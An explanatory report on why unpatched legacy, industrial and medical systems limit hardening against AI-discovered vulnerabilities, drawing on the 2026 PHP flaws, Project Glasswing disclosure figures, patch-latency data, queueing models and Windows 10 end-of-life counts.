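# Unpatched legacy and industrial systems as a limit on hardening against AI-found vulnerabilities

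## What hardening assumes, and which systems break the assumption

Hardening means making computer systems more difficult to attack or limiting the damage an attack can do. It includes replacing old equipment and isolating machines from networks, but its most familiar form is patching. A patch is a software change that removes a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make a system do something its owner did not allow.

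AI models now find vulnerabilities quickly and in large numbers, and both attackers and defenders can use them. The usual answer is for defenders to run the models on their own software and for suppliers to fix what they find, so that attackers have few vulnerabilities left to use. Such a plan will probably include budgets for scanning code and writing fixes, but people also have to install the fixes on each machine. Much old software, industrial equipment and medical equipment receives its patches years late or never.

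According to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects defenders to keep a structural advantage over attackers as AI improves, because defenders own or operate the environment and can monitor it, change it and define what counts as acceptable behaviour there. The agency added that this advantage is not guaranteed and requires investment. Hardening by patching depends on the ability to change the machine, so an owner who cannot change it gains little from learning of a flaw.

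### The life of one vulnerability

PHP is a programming language that runs on web servers, and by some estimates more than 70 percent of websites use it. In October 2026, its developers patched two related flaws that together set off a worldwide scramble. One of them, CVE-2026-109618 (a CVE is the public identifier for a disclosed vulnerability), has an unusually well-documented history.

The first signs of the flaw surfaced in 2024, during PHP's first outside security audit in several years, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. Nobody then knew how to run hostile code through it, and each proposed fix risked breaking existing websites, opening a new way to crash servers, or forcing changes to add-ons that outsiders maintain. The security team worked by consensus and could not agree on a fix, so work stalled and restarted for months.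 In 2026, people began scanning PHP with AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits each found the same two flaws in their audits. So did a researcher whom another security company, Calif, credits with the original discovery and with an exploit (working code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability). So many friendly groups found the same flaws in one year that it is prudent to assume attackers can find them too.

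Calif then reported the flaw to the PHP project on 11 August. A small team of volunteers and funded developers handles such reports. Daubois (2026), a member of the team, explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that no report gets a verdict until someone on the team has read it and tried to reproduce the flaw. AI can increase the number of reports much more easily than the number of people with deep knowledge of PHP's internals, who were few and had other duties. Calif's report settled the old argument about whether the flaw mattered, and from 11 August a fix was the top priority for the security staff of the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that pays some of PHP's developers.

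Writing the patch was hard because the flawed code handles nearly every request that a PHP site receives. Once the developers had a patch, they shared it early and in confidence with distributors, the organisations that package PHP for users, so that everyone could update as soon as the flaws became public. The plan nearly worked, but rumours spread on social media two days before the release. Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit at work, and the project brought the release forward by a day. Early on 21 October, one distributor, Chainguard, released software containing the fix before the others did. Chainguard did not reply when Greig asked about this. Later that day the project released four corrected versions. In *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), The PHP Foundation warned that under the right conditions the flaws let an attacker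 with no account run code on the server, and that everyone who uses PHP should update at once.

Until the patch was released, the flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability with no patch available. It then became an n-day, a publicly known vulnerability that many machines still have. Each server stays vulnerable until its owner installs the patch, normally after testing it on a copy of the system, because patches sometimes break things that worked.

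Operators had little time for testing in October. The NCSC's notice *Critical security issue affecting PHP* had told British organisations to prepare to update immediately, and *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (Kelly, 2026) reported that security agencies were telling owners to patch now or disconnect. Governments and companies around the world took websites offline on 21 October (Scribner, 2026, *Black October*). Other operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the package, and how to tell whether it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

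Owners who managed it had to patch again in November, when the project fixed seven more critical flaws. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) notes that the batch included a correction to an incomplete October fix.

A machine's patch latency is the time from a vulnerability's discovery to the installation of its patch on that machine. For a server whose owner updated on release day, it was 71 days counting from Calif's report, or roughly two years counting from the audit. Many servers will have taken far longer, and the scanning tools that found the flaw do not affect the delay between the patch's release and its installation.

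### How a patch helps attackers

A patch changes a program at or near the flaw, so anyone who has both the old and new versions can compare them and work out what the flaw was. This is easier with open-source software such as PHP, because the source code is public, than with closed software, where comparing the compiled programs is slower and takes more skill. In both cases the supplier has already found the flaw, and the attacker only has to write an exploit for it before owners install the patch.

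The PHP Foundation's complaint against Chainguard was that once the fixed software was out, any attacker could study the compiled fix while every other PHP user was still waiting for something to install. Distributors keep patches secret until an agreed time to prevent this.

It is difficult to say how much the comparison mattered to the PHP attacks. At least some attackers seem to have learned of the flaw by other means, because Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt four days before the release, when there was no public patch to compare. The leaked video gave attackers another source of hints. Kelly reported that a working exploit had appeared online in the final days before the release, but the Foundation examined several candidates on the eve of the release and found none that worked.

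A patch protects the owners who install it, but from the day it is released, attackers can use it to find the same flaw on everyone else's machines. Suppliers can't prevent this by keeping the patch secret, because then nobody could install it. Owners of versions that the supplier has abandoned are worst off. If their version contains the same faulty code, attackers can use the patch for its successor to find a flaw that these owners have no way to fix. A programme that uses AI to produce many more patches will reveal many more such flaws to attackers.

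### Four reasons a machine stays vulnerable

A count of vulnerable machines groups together owners in very different positions, and a plan that helps one may do nothing for another.

Sometimes no patch exists. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* that a further PHP flaw became public two days after the October release. On the morning of 19 November, 27 days after the disclosure, the project was still only announcing the update it expected to fix the flaw, so server owners had no patch to install during those weeks. For many PHP servers the gap is permanent, because the project issues patches only for version 8.2 and later. Older versions have reached end of life, the point after which a supplier issues no more security patches for a product. An analysis by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, cited by Greig, identified 5.1 million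 internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000, or about 15 percent, showed an end-of-life version. These machines are visible from the internet but are not confirmed victims. The security group Cisco Talos was more pessimistic, estimating that roughly half of the vulnerable PHP systems may never receive a patch.

In other cases the patch exists but has not reached the product. Few owners get software directly from its developers. When the rumours started in October, the PHP project already had a fix but said it could not release it immediately because the packaging was unfinished. A manufacturer that has built PHP into a device then has to adapt the patch, test it on the device and send out its own update before the customer can install it.

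Some owners have the patch but cannot install it. NCSC's *Security Architecture Anti-patterns* lists "the un-patchable system", one that has to run day and night, among its design mistakes. A patch may need hours or even days of downtime, so the owner postpones it. The postponed patches pile up until installing them all at once looks too risky, and the owner postpones that too. The owner also lacks a realistic test copy, so nobody can find out beforehand what a patch will break. The paper deals mainly with ordinary office and server systems, but the agency thinks many of its lessons carry over to operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor or control physical equipment, where an interruption can stop a production line or a pump.

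Some owners could install the patch but have not. Martin reported that the NCSC's annual report of November 2026 attributed even state-linked break-ins partly to this, because the attackers often used vulnerabilities for which victims had been slow to install an available patch. The agency's head, Richard Horne, blamed decades of "tech on the cheap", in which organisations kept end-of-life systems running and delayed upgrades to save money. Ignorance also contributes. Morey Haber, an adviser at the security company BeyondTrust, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* that most enterprises cannot continuously see what they have exposed to attack, and scan for vulnerabilities monthly, at best weekly, and in some cases quarterly.

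Deadlines and automatic updates reduce negligence, and liability may too. Pressure on suppliers speeds up a slow supply chain. None of these remedies helps when the supplier has stopped supporting a product or when a machine cannot safely stop. Here, a system is unpatchable if no patch exists or if the owner cannot install one without unacceptable cost or danger. The unpatched remainder is the share of machines that stay vulnerable however fast owners patch the others. A legacy system is any old system still in use. Some legacy systems get prompt patches from attentive suppliers, so a legacy system is not necessarily unpatchable or part of the unpatched remainder.

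Owners and critics will disagree about what counts as "unacceptable". The NCSC attributes round-the-clock systems that nobody can patch to a lack of foresight in their design. With spare components, an owner could update one part while another carried the load. The infrastructure would cost more, but the system might cost less over its lifetime. On this view, some owners can't patch because they or their predecessors didn't pay for the ability to. That may be a fair criticism, but their existing systems are still exposed.

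### The patch wave

At the start of May 2026, NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* warned organisations to expect far more patching than they were used to. The agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, wrote that AI, in sufficiently skilled hands, was showing the ability to exploit "technical debt" quickly and at scale. This is the backlog of technical problems that builds up when organisations prefer short-term gains to resilient products. The agency therefore expected a "forced correction" across all types of software, bringing a rush of updates that organisations would have to apply to everything they run.

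Most of the advice concerned speed. According to Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’*, owners should start with internet-facing systems and work inwards, switch on automatic updates where they can, rank patches by risk where they can't, and check that their suppliers are ready. In the same article, Lionel Litty, the security chief of Menlo Security, pointed to Mozilla's recent Firefox fixes as a sign of the scale to come. Mozilla had just fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, compared with 22 found by the previous Claude model.

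Paganini (2026), in *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*, quotes Whitehouse's caution that "patching alone will not always suffice". Some of the backlog sits in end-of-life or legacy technology that no longer receives updates. Owners will have to replace this technology or bring it back within support, especially where outsiders can reach it. The agency also exempted safety-critical systems from its rule of updating by default. Industrial and medical equipment can belong to both groups, for which the agency's main advice to patch faster is insufficient or even wrong.

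By November, according to Horne, large suppliers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a very widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. Martin reported that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The NCSC's tone still hardened, and in December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, reasoning that progress in the most advanced models changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

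When Whitehouse wrote in May, Anthropic and OpenAI were keeping their strongest bug-finding models from the public while software suppliers used them to repair their own products. This is a form of access restriction, which means limiting who can use an AI model's offensive cyber abilities, whether by withholding the model, vetting its users, filtering their requests or removing the ability. The delay gives suppliers and owners time to patch. Some people draw a stronger conclusion from the machines that nobody will ever patch. They argue that because AI finds exploitable flaws faster than people could before, and some systems with such flaws cannot be fixed, governments and AI companies must restrict access to offensive AI.

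## Measuring how long a fix takes to reach the machine

The argument for restricting offensive AI depends partly on how quickly owners fix flaws. If they fixed most flaws within days of discovery, attackers with the same AI tools would gain much less from finding them. Patch latency is the sum of several delays, and different people are responsible for each, so anyone judging a hardening plan needs to measure them separately.

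### Stages, clocks and medians

Fixing a flaw in widely shared software takes roughly these stages. Someone finds a possible flaw, and someone checks that it is real. The finder reports it to the software's maintainers, who write the first patch, called the upstream fix. Companies that build the software into their own products then adapt the fix, and finally the owner of each machine installs the update.

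Most published figures for "time to patch" cover only one or two of these stages. Two figures can differ a lot just because one is measured from when a researcher found the flaw and the other from when the owner's scanner first detected it.

The usual summary is the median, the time by which half the cases are finished. Suppose ten machines have a flaw, and their owners patch six within nine days and leave the other four for ten years. The median is at most nine days, and it would be the same if the last four had taken two weeks.

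*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) analysed more than a billion repair records that the security company Qualys collected over four yearly cycles. The records cover flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have used, kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In 2025, the median time from detecting a flaw to closing it was still 9 days. But 35 percent of instances (roughly, one flaw on one machine) were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27 percent in 2024. About 9 percent, or 47 million instances, had no prospect of being closed soon.

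The last two figures come from a survival curve, which plots the share of instances still open each week after the listing. The curve is more useful than a median for judging hardening because it shows the slow cases. It also includes machines that nobody has patched. Averaging only completed repairs, a common error, leaves those machines out, so the result looks better as their number grows.

### From finding to fixing: Project Glasswing

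The fullest public record of the early stages comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026. About 50 partner organisations used Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic was withholding from the public, to look for flaws in their own software. They found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in the first weeks. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and publishes running totals for that work.

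The first totals appeared on 22 May. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the high-severity counts. Coopersmith (2026) posted the counts for all severities to a security mailing list the next day, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November column comes from the dashboard's latest update, which reports all severities together (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | High or critical, 22 May | All severities, 22 May | All severities, 2 November |
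|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 6,202 (Claude's estimate) | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 | not given | 6,376 |
| Valid | 1,587 | not given | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched upstream | 75 | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws reported to them, or 14 percent. For all severities, they had patched 97 of 1,596, or 6 percent. Dividing 75 by 23,019 gives 0.3 percent, but this is a poor measure of how fast maintainers work because they had not yet heard of most of the 23,019.

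People assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 candidates rated high or critical. Of those, 90.6 percent were real flaws, and 1,094 (62.4 percent) kept their high or critical rating. At that rate, all 6,202 candidates would yield nearly 3,900 severe flaws. The 530 reported flaws do not all come from the 1,094, because Anthropic sent some without any outside check to maintainers who preferred to receive everything at once. For those, Claude's own estimate is the only severity rating.

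Anthropic also wrote that a high or critical flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. Since 86 percent of the 530 reported flaws are still unpatched, that average presumably covers only finished repairs, and the eventual average for all of them must be much longer.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most of the reports were recent, and its disclosure policy normally gives maintainers 90 days before details become public, so more patches would follow. Its count of patches was probably too low, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. The maintainers were also overloaded. Several said they had very little capacity left, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

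The November figures show that the first reason, the 90-day window, cannot account for most of the gap. By then, every report from before 22 May was more than five months old. Maintainers had patched 629 of 5,087 reported flaws, about 12 percent, twice the share in May. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover only 39 percent of them. The true maximum is a little higher, because Anthropic has since found that many reported findings were duplicates and stopped counting them. Some of the missing patches may not be needed, since 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went out without an outside check and may contain false positives.

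Companies that repair their own code have moved much faster. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic security product used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says these companies were faster largely because they don't have to go through volunteer maintainers and a confidential disclosure process.

### Disputes over the figures

In June, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck estimated in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026) that Anthropic had taken about 60 days to send its first 1,596 reports, and that at this pace it would need about 2.4 years to get through all 23,019 candidates. Between May and November, Claude models added 14,947 candidates to the list, while the number of reported flaws rose by 3,491.

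*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the dashboard in September with the ledger, the entry-by-entry list that Anthropic publishes beside it. There were 26,153 candidates by then. The dashboard listed 421 as patched, but the ledger listed only 202 as fixed. The ledger also contained 247 entries that Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates, which Garrity took as a reason to doubt the company's claim that 91.4 percent of assessed findings were real. That inference is weak because an entry also counts as withdrawn when someone edits its details and the finding gets a new entry (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026), but the gap between the 421 patched and the 202 fixed is harder to explain.

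In Garrity's comparison of findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 percent. If the other findings are similar, the number of severe flaws is around two-fifths lower than Claude's estimates suggest, which fits the 62.4 percent that survived assessment in May. Some of the delay in patching may then be sensible, since maintainers may be postponing fixes for flaws they consider minor.

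On 8 June, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, that there was "something fishy" about the data, and that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Withholding details of unpatched flaws is normal practice, and for good reason. So that findings can be checked later, the ledger contains a hash of each one, a digital fingerprint that would no longer match if Anthropic changed the description. But an outsider can't tell from a hash whether an undisclosed flaw is real or serious, so Schneier's objection still holds for most of the 37,966 candidates.

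### After the upstream fix

Anthropic warns that "patched upstream" does not mean owners have installed the patch. For equipment in hospitals and power grids, the gap between a patch's release and its installation is long. In *AI Sped Discovery, Not Delivery*, an article for the RSA Conference (a security industry event), Agarwal traces two cases from 2026.

Reviewers using AI found nine flaws in two programs, taking less than a week for each. One program is DCMTK, an open-source toolkit that manufacturers build into medical imaging systems. The other is libIEC61850, which handles control and protection messages inside electrical substations. The reviewers' reports were precise enough for both sets of maintainers to confirm the flaws and start publishing fixes within a day.

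DCMTK's maintainers began adding fixes to the public development code on 12 May, and the official advisory explaining them came seven weeks later. At that point the fixes were available only in a snapshot of the source code, not in a numbered release. For libIEC61850, the first fixes appeared on 8 May, and the release and advisory both came 76 days later, on 23 July.

After those 76 days, a hospital or utility still has to wait for the manufacturer of the finished product to build a new version and put it through conformance or safety tests. The owner then has to find a maintenance window, and sometimes a technician has to visit the site. These steps mostly have to happen in sequence, because formal testing of a patch can't start until there is a supported release to test. Most hospitals and utilities can't shorten the process by rebuilding the product themselves.

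Meanwhile, anyone could read the fixes in the public code, although few people would have recognised what they were for. Attackers can study such fixes to find the flaws they repair. Agarwal cites the software company Ivanti, which shipped what looked like a routine release in February 2025. Investigators at Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, judged that a group linked to China had probably studied the release, and that the group was attacking customers by mid-March, weeks before Ivanti's advisory. Neither of the 2026 advisories reports any attacks. Agarwal suggests that when a fix must be published before a release is ready, the maintainers should immediately issue an interim warning naming the affected component and versions.

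Two cases are too few to establish how long such delays usually last, but they show that a precise report and a patch within a day do not necessarily shorten the later stages. A programme that measures success by upstream fixes would have recorded both cases as finished in May.

### What ordinary organisations install

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) provides the best-known figures on installation, using data from October 2024 to November 2025. Its patching figures cover more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* (2026). Those organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws from CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. The 43 days presumably covers only the flaws that were fully fixed,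 so a median for all the flaws would be longer or might not exist yet.

Verizon's figure is 43 days and that of Qualys, which supplied data for the same report, is 9, probably because they count different things. Qualys counts individual instances of a flaw, while Verizon seems to treat a flaw as resolved only when an organisation has removed it everywhere. An organisation that patches 99 laptops in a week but overlooks one server until much later would look slow by Verizon's measure. It would look fast by Qualys's, even though an attacker may need only that server.

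Abbasi found that owners closed more instances in 2025 than in any earlier year, but the number linked to the catalogue rose from 296 million to 527 million. In Verizon's sample, the typical organisation had 16 catalogue flaws to fix, up from 11. runZero's *Beyond bugs* quotes the Verizon researchers' finding that organisations at their best fix 30 to 40 percent of instances in the first week after detection. The researchers wondered whether they had measured a "speed of light" for patching. If that is a limit, it applies to organisations that rely on people to approve, schedule and check each change. Abbasi concludes that owners should automate repair, but Qualys promotes that approach and so has an interest in the conclusion.

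Nearly all of these data predate the surge in AI-found flaws, and owners have had much more to install since then. *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026* (Ullrich, 2026) reports that Microsoft's release for that month alone addressed 622 vulnerabilities, not counting another 427 in the code underlying its browser. The catalogue also contains flaws that owners have unusually strong reasons to fix, so the figures may overstate how well they patch everything else.

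Attackers also keep using old flaws. Cisco Talos' *Patch, track, repeat* (2026) counted 241 additions to the catalogue in 2025, of which 94 (39 percent) had identifiers from 2024 or earlier. Attackers evidently still found enough unpatched machines to make those flaws worth using.

### How soon attackers arrive

Patch latency matters most in relation to the time attackers need. Here, too, the headline numbers disagree because the definitions do.

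Mandiant estimates that the mean time to exploit was minus 7 days in 2025, meaning that exploitation began on average a week before a patch was available (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). The figure was 63 days in 2018 and minus 1 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* draws on the firm's own investigations of targeted attacks, so its sample probably contains more than the usual share of skilled intruders who use zero-days. A few flaws that spies used for months before anyone noticed can also pull the mean below zero, even if attackers took weeks to exploit most of the others.

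VulnCheck measures time to exploitation from the date a flaw's CVE record is published, and it includes every flaw for which evidence of exploitation first emerged in the period. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports 495 such flaws in the first half of 2026. For 23.4 percent of them, exploitation had started on or before the day of publication, down from 28.9 percent in 2025. The median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days to 80.

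VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives the full spread, which is more informative than the median. Attackers first used 75 of the flaws (15 percent) between one and 31 days after publication, and 156 (32 percent) between 32 days and a year. For another 148 (30 percent), the first evidence of exploitation came after more than a year, including 55 for which it came after more than four years.

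*State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) explains that VulnCheck uses the CVE date as a stand-in for when defenders learn of a flaw. However, Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine, in *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, that suppliers had sometimes warned customers first and the CVE record had come later, after attacks had begun. Some of the 23.4 percent were therefore not zero-days, and an owner who acted quickly could have patched in time.

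The benefit of a shorter latency depends on when exploitation begins. It does not help against a zero-day. When exploitation starts in the first month, patching a week or two sooner can decide whether an intruder gets in. US guidance for federal agencies now calls for patching within as little as three days in the most dangerous cases, far less than Verizon's figure of 43 days. When exploitation first occurs after a year or more, a reasonably diligent owner has already patched, and the machines likely to be compromised are those whose owners could not patch or never did.

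Attackers never use most flaws. In the first half of 2026, the number of published CVEs rose by 45 percent over the previous six months, but the number of newly exploited flaws rose by only 10 percent. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, Garrity could confirm exploitation for 14, or 1.3 percent, which is close to the rate for flaws in general. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, as in 2024 and 2025. However, Rapid7 (2026), another security company, reports that the number of newly disclosed severe flaws with confirmed exploitation rose from 71 to 146 in 2025. The two companies count different sets of flaws, and evidence of exploitation often emerges months late, so it is too early to conclude that AI discovery has not changed attacks.

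### When the queue grows faster than the repairs

Glasswing's growing list of candidates and the overloaded owners in Verizon's data have the same basic structure, a queue in which work arrives faster than people complete it. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, a paper from June, turned this into a mathematical model. For each system in an organisation, let B be the backlog of known flaws that need fixing, *a* the rate at which new ones join it, and μ the repair capacity, the most that people can fix in a given time. The backlog then changes at the rate

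dB/dt = *a* − min(B, μ)

so repairs run at full capacity whenever there is enough to do. The arrival rate is

*a* = θ × k × λ × U

where U is the number of flaws still undiscovered, λ is the normal rate at which people find them, k is the factor by which AI speeds up discovery, and θ is the fraction of discoveries that need action. The backlog is stable only if, over the long run, average arrivals stay below average repair capacity. Otherwise it grows without limit.

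Suppose a team can repair ten flaws a week and eight arrive. If AI triples the rate of discovery, 24 arrive each week and the backlog grows by 14 a week, reaching 728 after a year.

Faster discovery alone can't sustain such growth indefinitely. Each discovery reduces U, the stock of undiscovered flaws, and if nobody introduced new ones, the stock would eventually run out and the team would catch up. In practice, new code and changed settings keep adding flaws. In the long run, discoveries can only keep pace with these additions, however large k is. Faster discovery therefore causes a surge, which may last for years if the stock of old flaws is large. The overload becomes permanent only if people add flaws needing repair faster than the team can fix them. The model supports the expectation of a difficult transition more than the idea that defenders must lose.

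Faghani also simulated attacks spreading through a network of 260 systems. With discovery running at eight times the normal rate on a network with a few highly connected hubs, doubling the repair capacity left a risk score of 0.657. Weakening the connections between systems by 60 percent left it at 0.828, and doing both brought it to 0.623. Faster repair did better than weaker connections in these results, although the paper's abstract emphasizes that weaker connections can reduce spreading more than faster repair does.

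The simulation uses invented parameters, and Faghani asks readers to treat the results as qualitative. The model also omits much of what makes patching slow. It treats repair as a steady flow and doesn't distinguish easy patches from difficult ones, or represent suppliers' release cycles and testing as separate stages. Most importantly for legacy equipment, it doesn't separately examine systems that nobody can patch. For such a system μ is zero, and the stability condition fails as soon as someone finds a flaw that needs fixing, whatever the value of k. An organisation could therefore satisfy the condition on average while the backlog on its oldest machines kept growing.

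A second model, from October, adds attackers. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) describes flaws that arrive at random at an average rate γ and a team that patches them at an average rate μ. If γ is smaller than μ, the mean time from the defender's discovery of a flaw to its repair is 1/(μ − γ). The delay therefore grows sharply as the team nears capacity. If the team can patch 10 flaws a week, an increase in arrivals from 8 to 9.5 a week lengthens the mean delay from half a week to two weeks.

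While a flaw is open, attackers gather around it, and in the main version of the model each active attacker draws in others. The expected number of attacks per flaw is finite only if the attackers' growth rate is lower than both the defender's rate of discovery and the spare patching capacity, μ − γ, and is infinite otherwise. Cosandal and colleagues point out that a few flaws that stay open for an unusually long time are enough to make the average infinite, so an infinite average does not mean that every flaw attracts endless attacks. They also give an example in which AI speeds up attack and defence by the same factor and the defenders still lose, because their discovery of flaws becomes the bottleneck.

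The assumption that attackers keep attracting more attackers is strong, and the paper includes an alternative in which interest fades. Even so, the result is a good reason to distrust medians, since the slowest repairs can account for most of the expected harm. But in this model, too, every flaw is eventually patched as long as the queue is stable, so the model cannot represent a machine that stays vulnerable permanently.

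### The machines that never get a patch

A simple calculation shows what such machines do to a hardening plan. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose that a patch comes out today and that 80 percent of the vulnerable machines will receive it with a half-life of 30 days, meaning that half of those still waiting get patched in each 30-day period. The other 20 percent never will. If R is the unpatched remainder and h the half-life in days, the share still vulnerable after t days is

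V(t) = R + (1 − R) × 2^(−t/h)

After 180 days, six half-lives have passed and 1/64 of the patchable machines are still unpatched. These make up 1.25 percent of all machines, so together with the 20 percent that can't be patched, 21.25 percent are vulnerable. Suppose an expensive programme cuts the half-life from 30 days to 15. The vulnerable share after 180 days is then about 20.02 percent, little more than one percentage point lower.

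The results are very different in the first weeks. The table compares the two cases with a third, in which patching stays slow but owners make half of the unpatchable machines patchable.

| Days after the patch | 30-day half-life, 20% never | 15-day half-life, 20% never | 30-day half-life, 10% never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 88.1% | 77.9% | 86.6% |
| 14 | 77.9% | 61.9% | 75.1% |
| 30 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 55.0% |
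| 90 | 30.0% | 21.3% | 21.3% |
| 180 | 21.25% | 20.02% | 11.4% |

Faster patching makes the most difference on day 30, when it protects an extra 20 machines in every hundred. Over the 180 days, it also cuts the total time that a hundred machines spend vulnerable by nearly a quarter, from about 7,010 machine-days to 5,330. Since a new patch also helps attackers, the early weeks may well be the most dangerous, so a programme that speeds up patching can be worth its cost even though it hardly changes the final figure.

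Reducing the remainder helps less than faster patching for the first three months and far more after that. An owner worried about a criminal campaign next week should prioritize faster patching, while one worried about an intruder who can wait, or about flaws that attackers start using years later, needs to reduce the remainder.

The calculation assumes that machines are patched independently and at a steady rate, and that all are equally attractive to attackers. None of these assumptions holds in practice. For example, unpatched printers on an isolated network would matter much less than the same number of unpatched pump controllers exposed to the internet.

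Nobody has measured the true remainder across all kinds of machines, and the 20 percent is not an estimate of it. Qualys's 9 percent is a rough guide for known exploited flaws on the machines in its records. If that 9 percent stayed open permanently, a half-life of about 15.5 days for the rest would give its figure of 35 percent open on day 28. The estimates for PHP were higher, and the share depends heavily on the product and on whether anyone still supports it.

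## Finding the software that no supplier will fix

To find the software that no supplier will fix, owners need to know which machines they have, what software runs on each, and whether anyone still issues patches for it. They can't work this out from worldwide estimates, so they usually use an inventory of machines, the suppliers' published support dates, and a list of the components inside each product. All three have gaps, which tend to be largest for old equipment.

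### Inventories and support dates

An owner can build an inventory by installing a small reporting program on every computer, by scanning the network (sending queries and recording which devices answer), by listening to network traffic, or by walking round the building with the purchase records. The reporting program gives the most detail, but it can't run on most printers, infusion pumps or programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which are small industrial computers that read sensors and drive motors, valves and switches. A network scan misses any device that is off or unreachable, and it may identify a device's maker but not the version of its firmware, the software built into the device. Equipment that a contractor installed and maintains may not be in anyone's records.

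The owner then looks up when support ends for each product and version. These dates can change. Microsoft ended routine support for most editions of Windows 10 in October 2025 and offered Extended Security Updates to owners who enrolled their machines. The scheme was due to last one year for home users, but in June 2026 Microsoft extended it to 12 October 2027. According to Bissett (2026), in *Microsoft Moved the Windows 10 Deadline in a Footnote*, Microsoft made the change through an editor's note on a blog post and a quiet edit to a product page. Bissett runs a website dedicated to tracking support dates, and four of its pages still gave the old date 76 days later.

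Even a correct date does not show whether a particular machine gets patches. On 8 September 2026 Microsoft released 966 fixes, 105 of them for critical flaws, and attackers were already using two of the flaws. Bissett points out that a Windows 10 PC got none of these fixes unless its owner had enrolled it. One PC may get patches while another running the same version of Windows does not, so the inventory has to record enrolment as well as version.

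### How many machines still run Windows 10

Windows 10 is the best-documented case of ageing software in wide use, but figures for it differ widely because they count different things. WinFuture's *Windows 11 legt unaufhaltsam zu* (2026), which reports monthly numbers from the web-analytics company StatCounter, puts its share of desktop Windows use worldwide at 25.22 percent in October 2026. The share was 42.7 percent in November 2025, just after routine support ended. TechPlugged's *Windows 10 refuses to fade as Windows 11 adoption continues to stall* explains that StatCounter measures traffic to a sample of websites and mixes home and business computers. The figures therefore give heavy weight to PCs used for browsing all day and omit those that never open a web page, such as a PC that controls a laboratory instrument.

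The series is also erratic. Windows Report's *Windows 11 Market Share Explodes to 72.78% in February 2026* reported that Windows 10's share fell 9.5 percentage points in a single month, to 26.27 percent. By August it was back above 30 percent, though it is unlikely that so many people had reinstalled the older system. WinFuture's *Windows 10 fällt auf historisches Tief* (2026) treats the numbers as a rough guide and notes that sharp swings on one continent had distorted several earlier months. The declines in September and October are more convincing because they appeared in every region.

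Lansweeper, which sells inventory software, counts machines directly. In July 2026 it found Windows 10 on 16.9 percent of the Windows devices it had scanned, down from about 50 percent a year earlier, according to WinFuture's *Windows 10 noch auf jedem sechsten PC* (2026). The share was higher in small and medium-sized companies (21.4 percent), retail (22.7 percent), and health care and pharmaceuticals (23 percent). This method includes machines that never browse the web, but only in organisations that keep an inventory, and these are probably better run than most.

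Lansweeper also found that migration had almost stopped. It thinks owners have already moved most of the easy machines, and that the rest face a technical, organisational or financial obstacle. Medical devices, industrial machines and shop tills often depend on one version of Windows until the manufacturer certifies a newer one, and for some products no newer version exists.

The average Windows 10 device in Lansweeper's data had 1,903 known vulnerabilities, compared with 652 for Windows 11. The Windows 10 average includes machines that receive extended updates, so it is a poor measure of how much worse off machines without those updates are.

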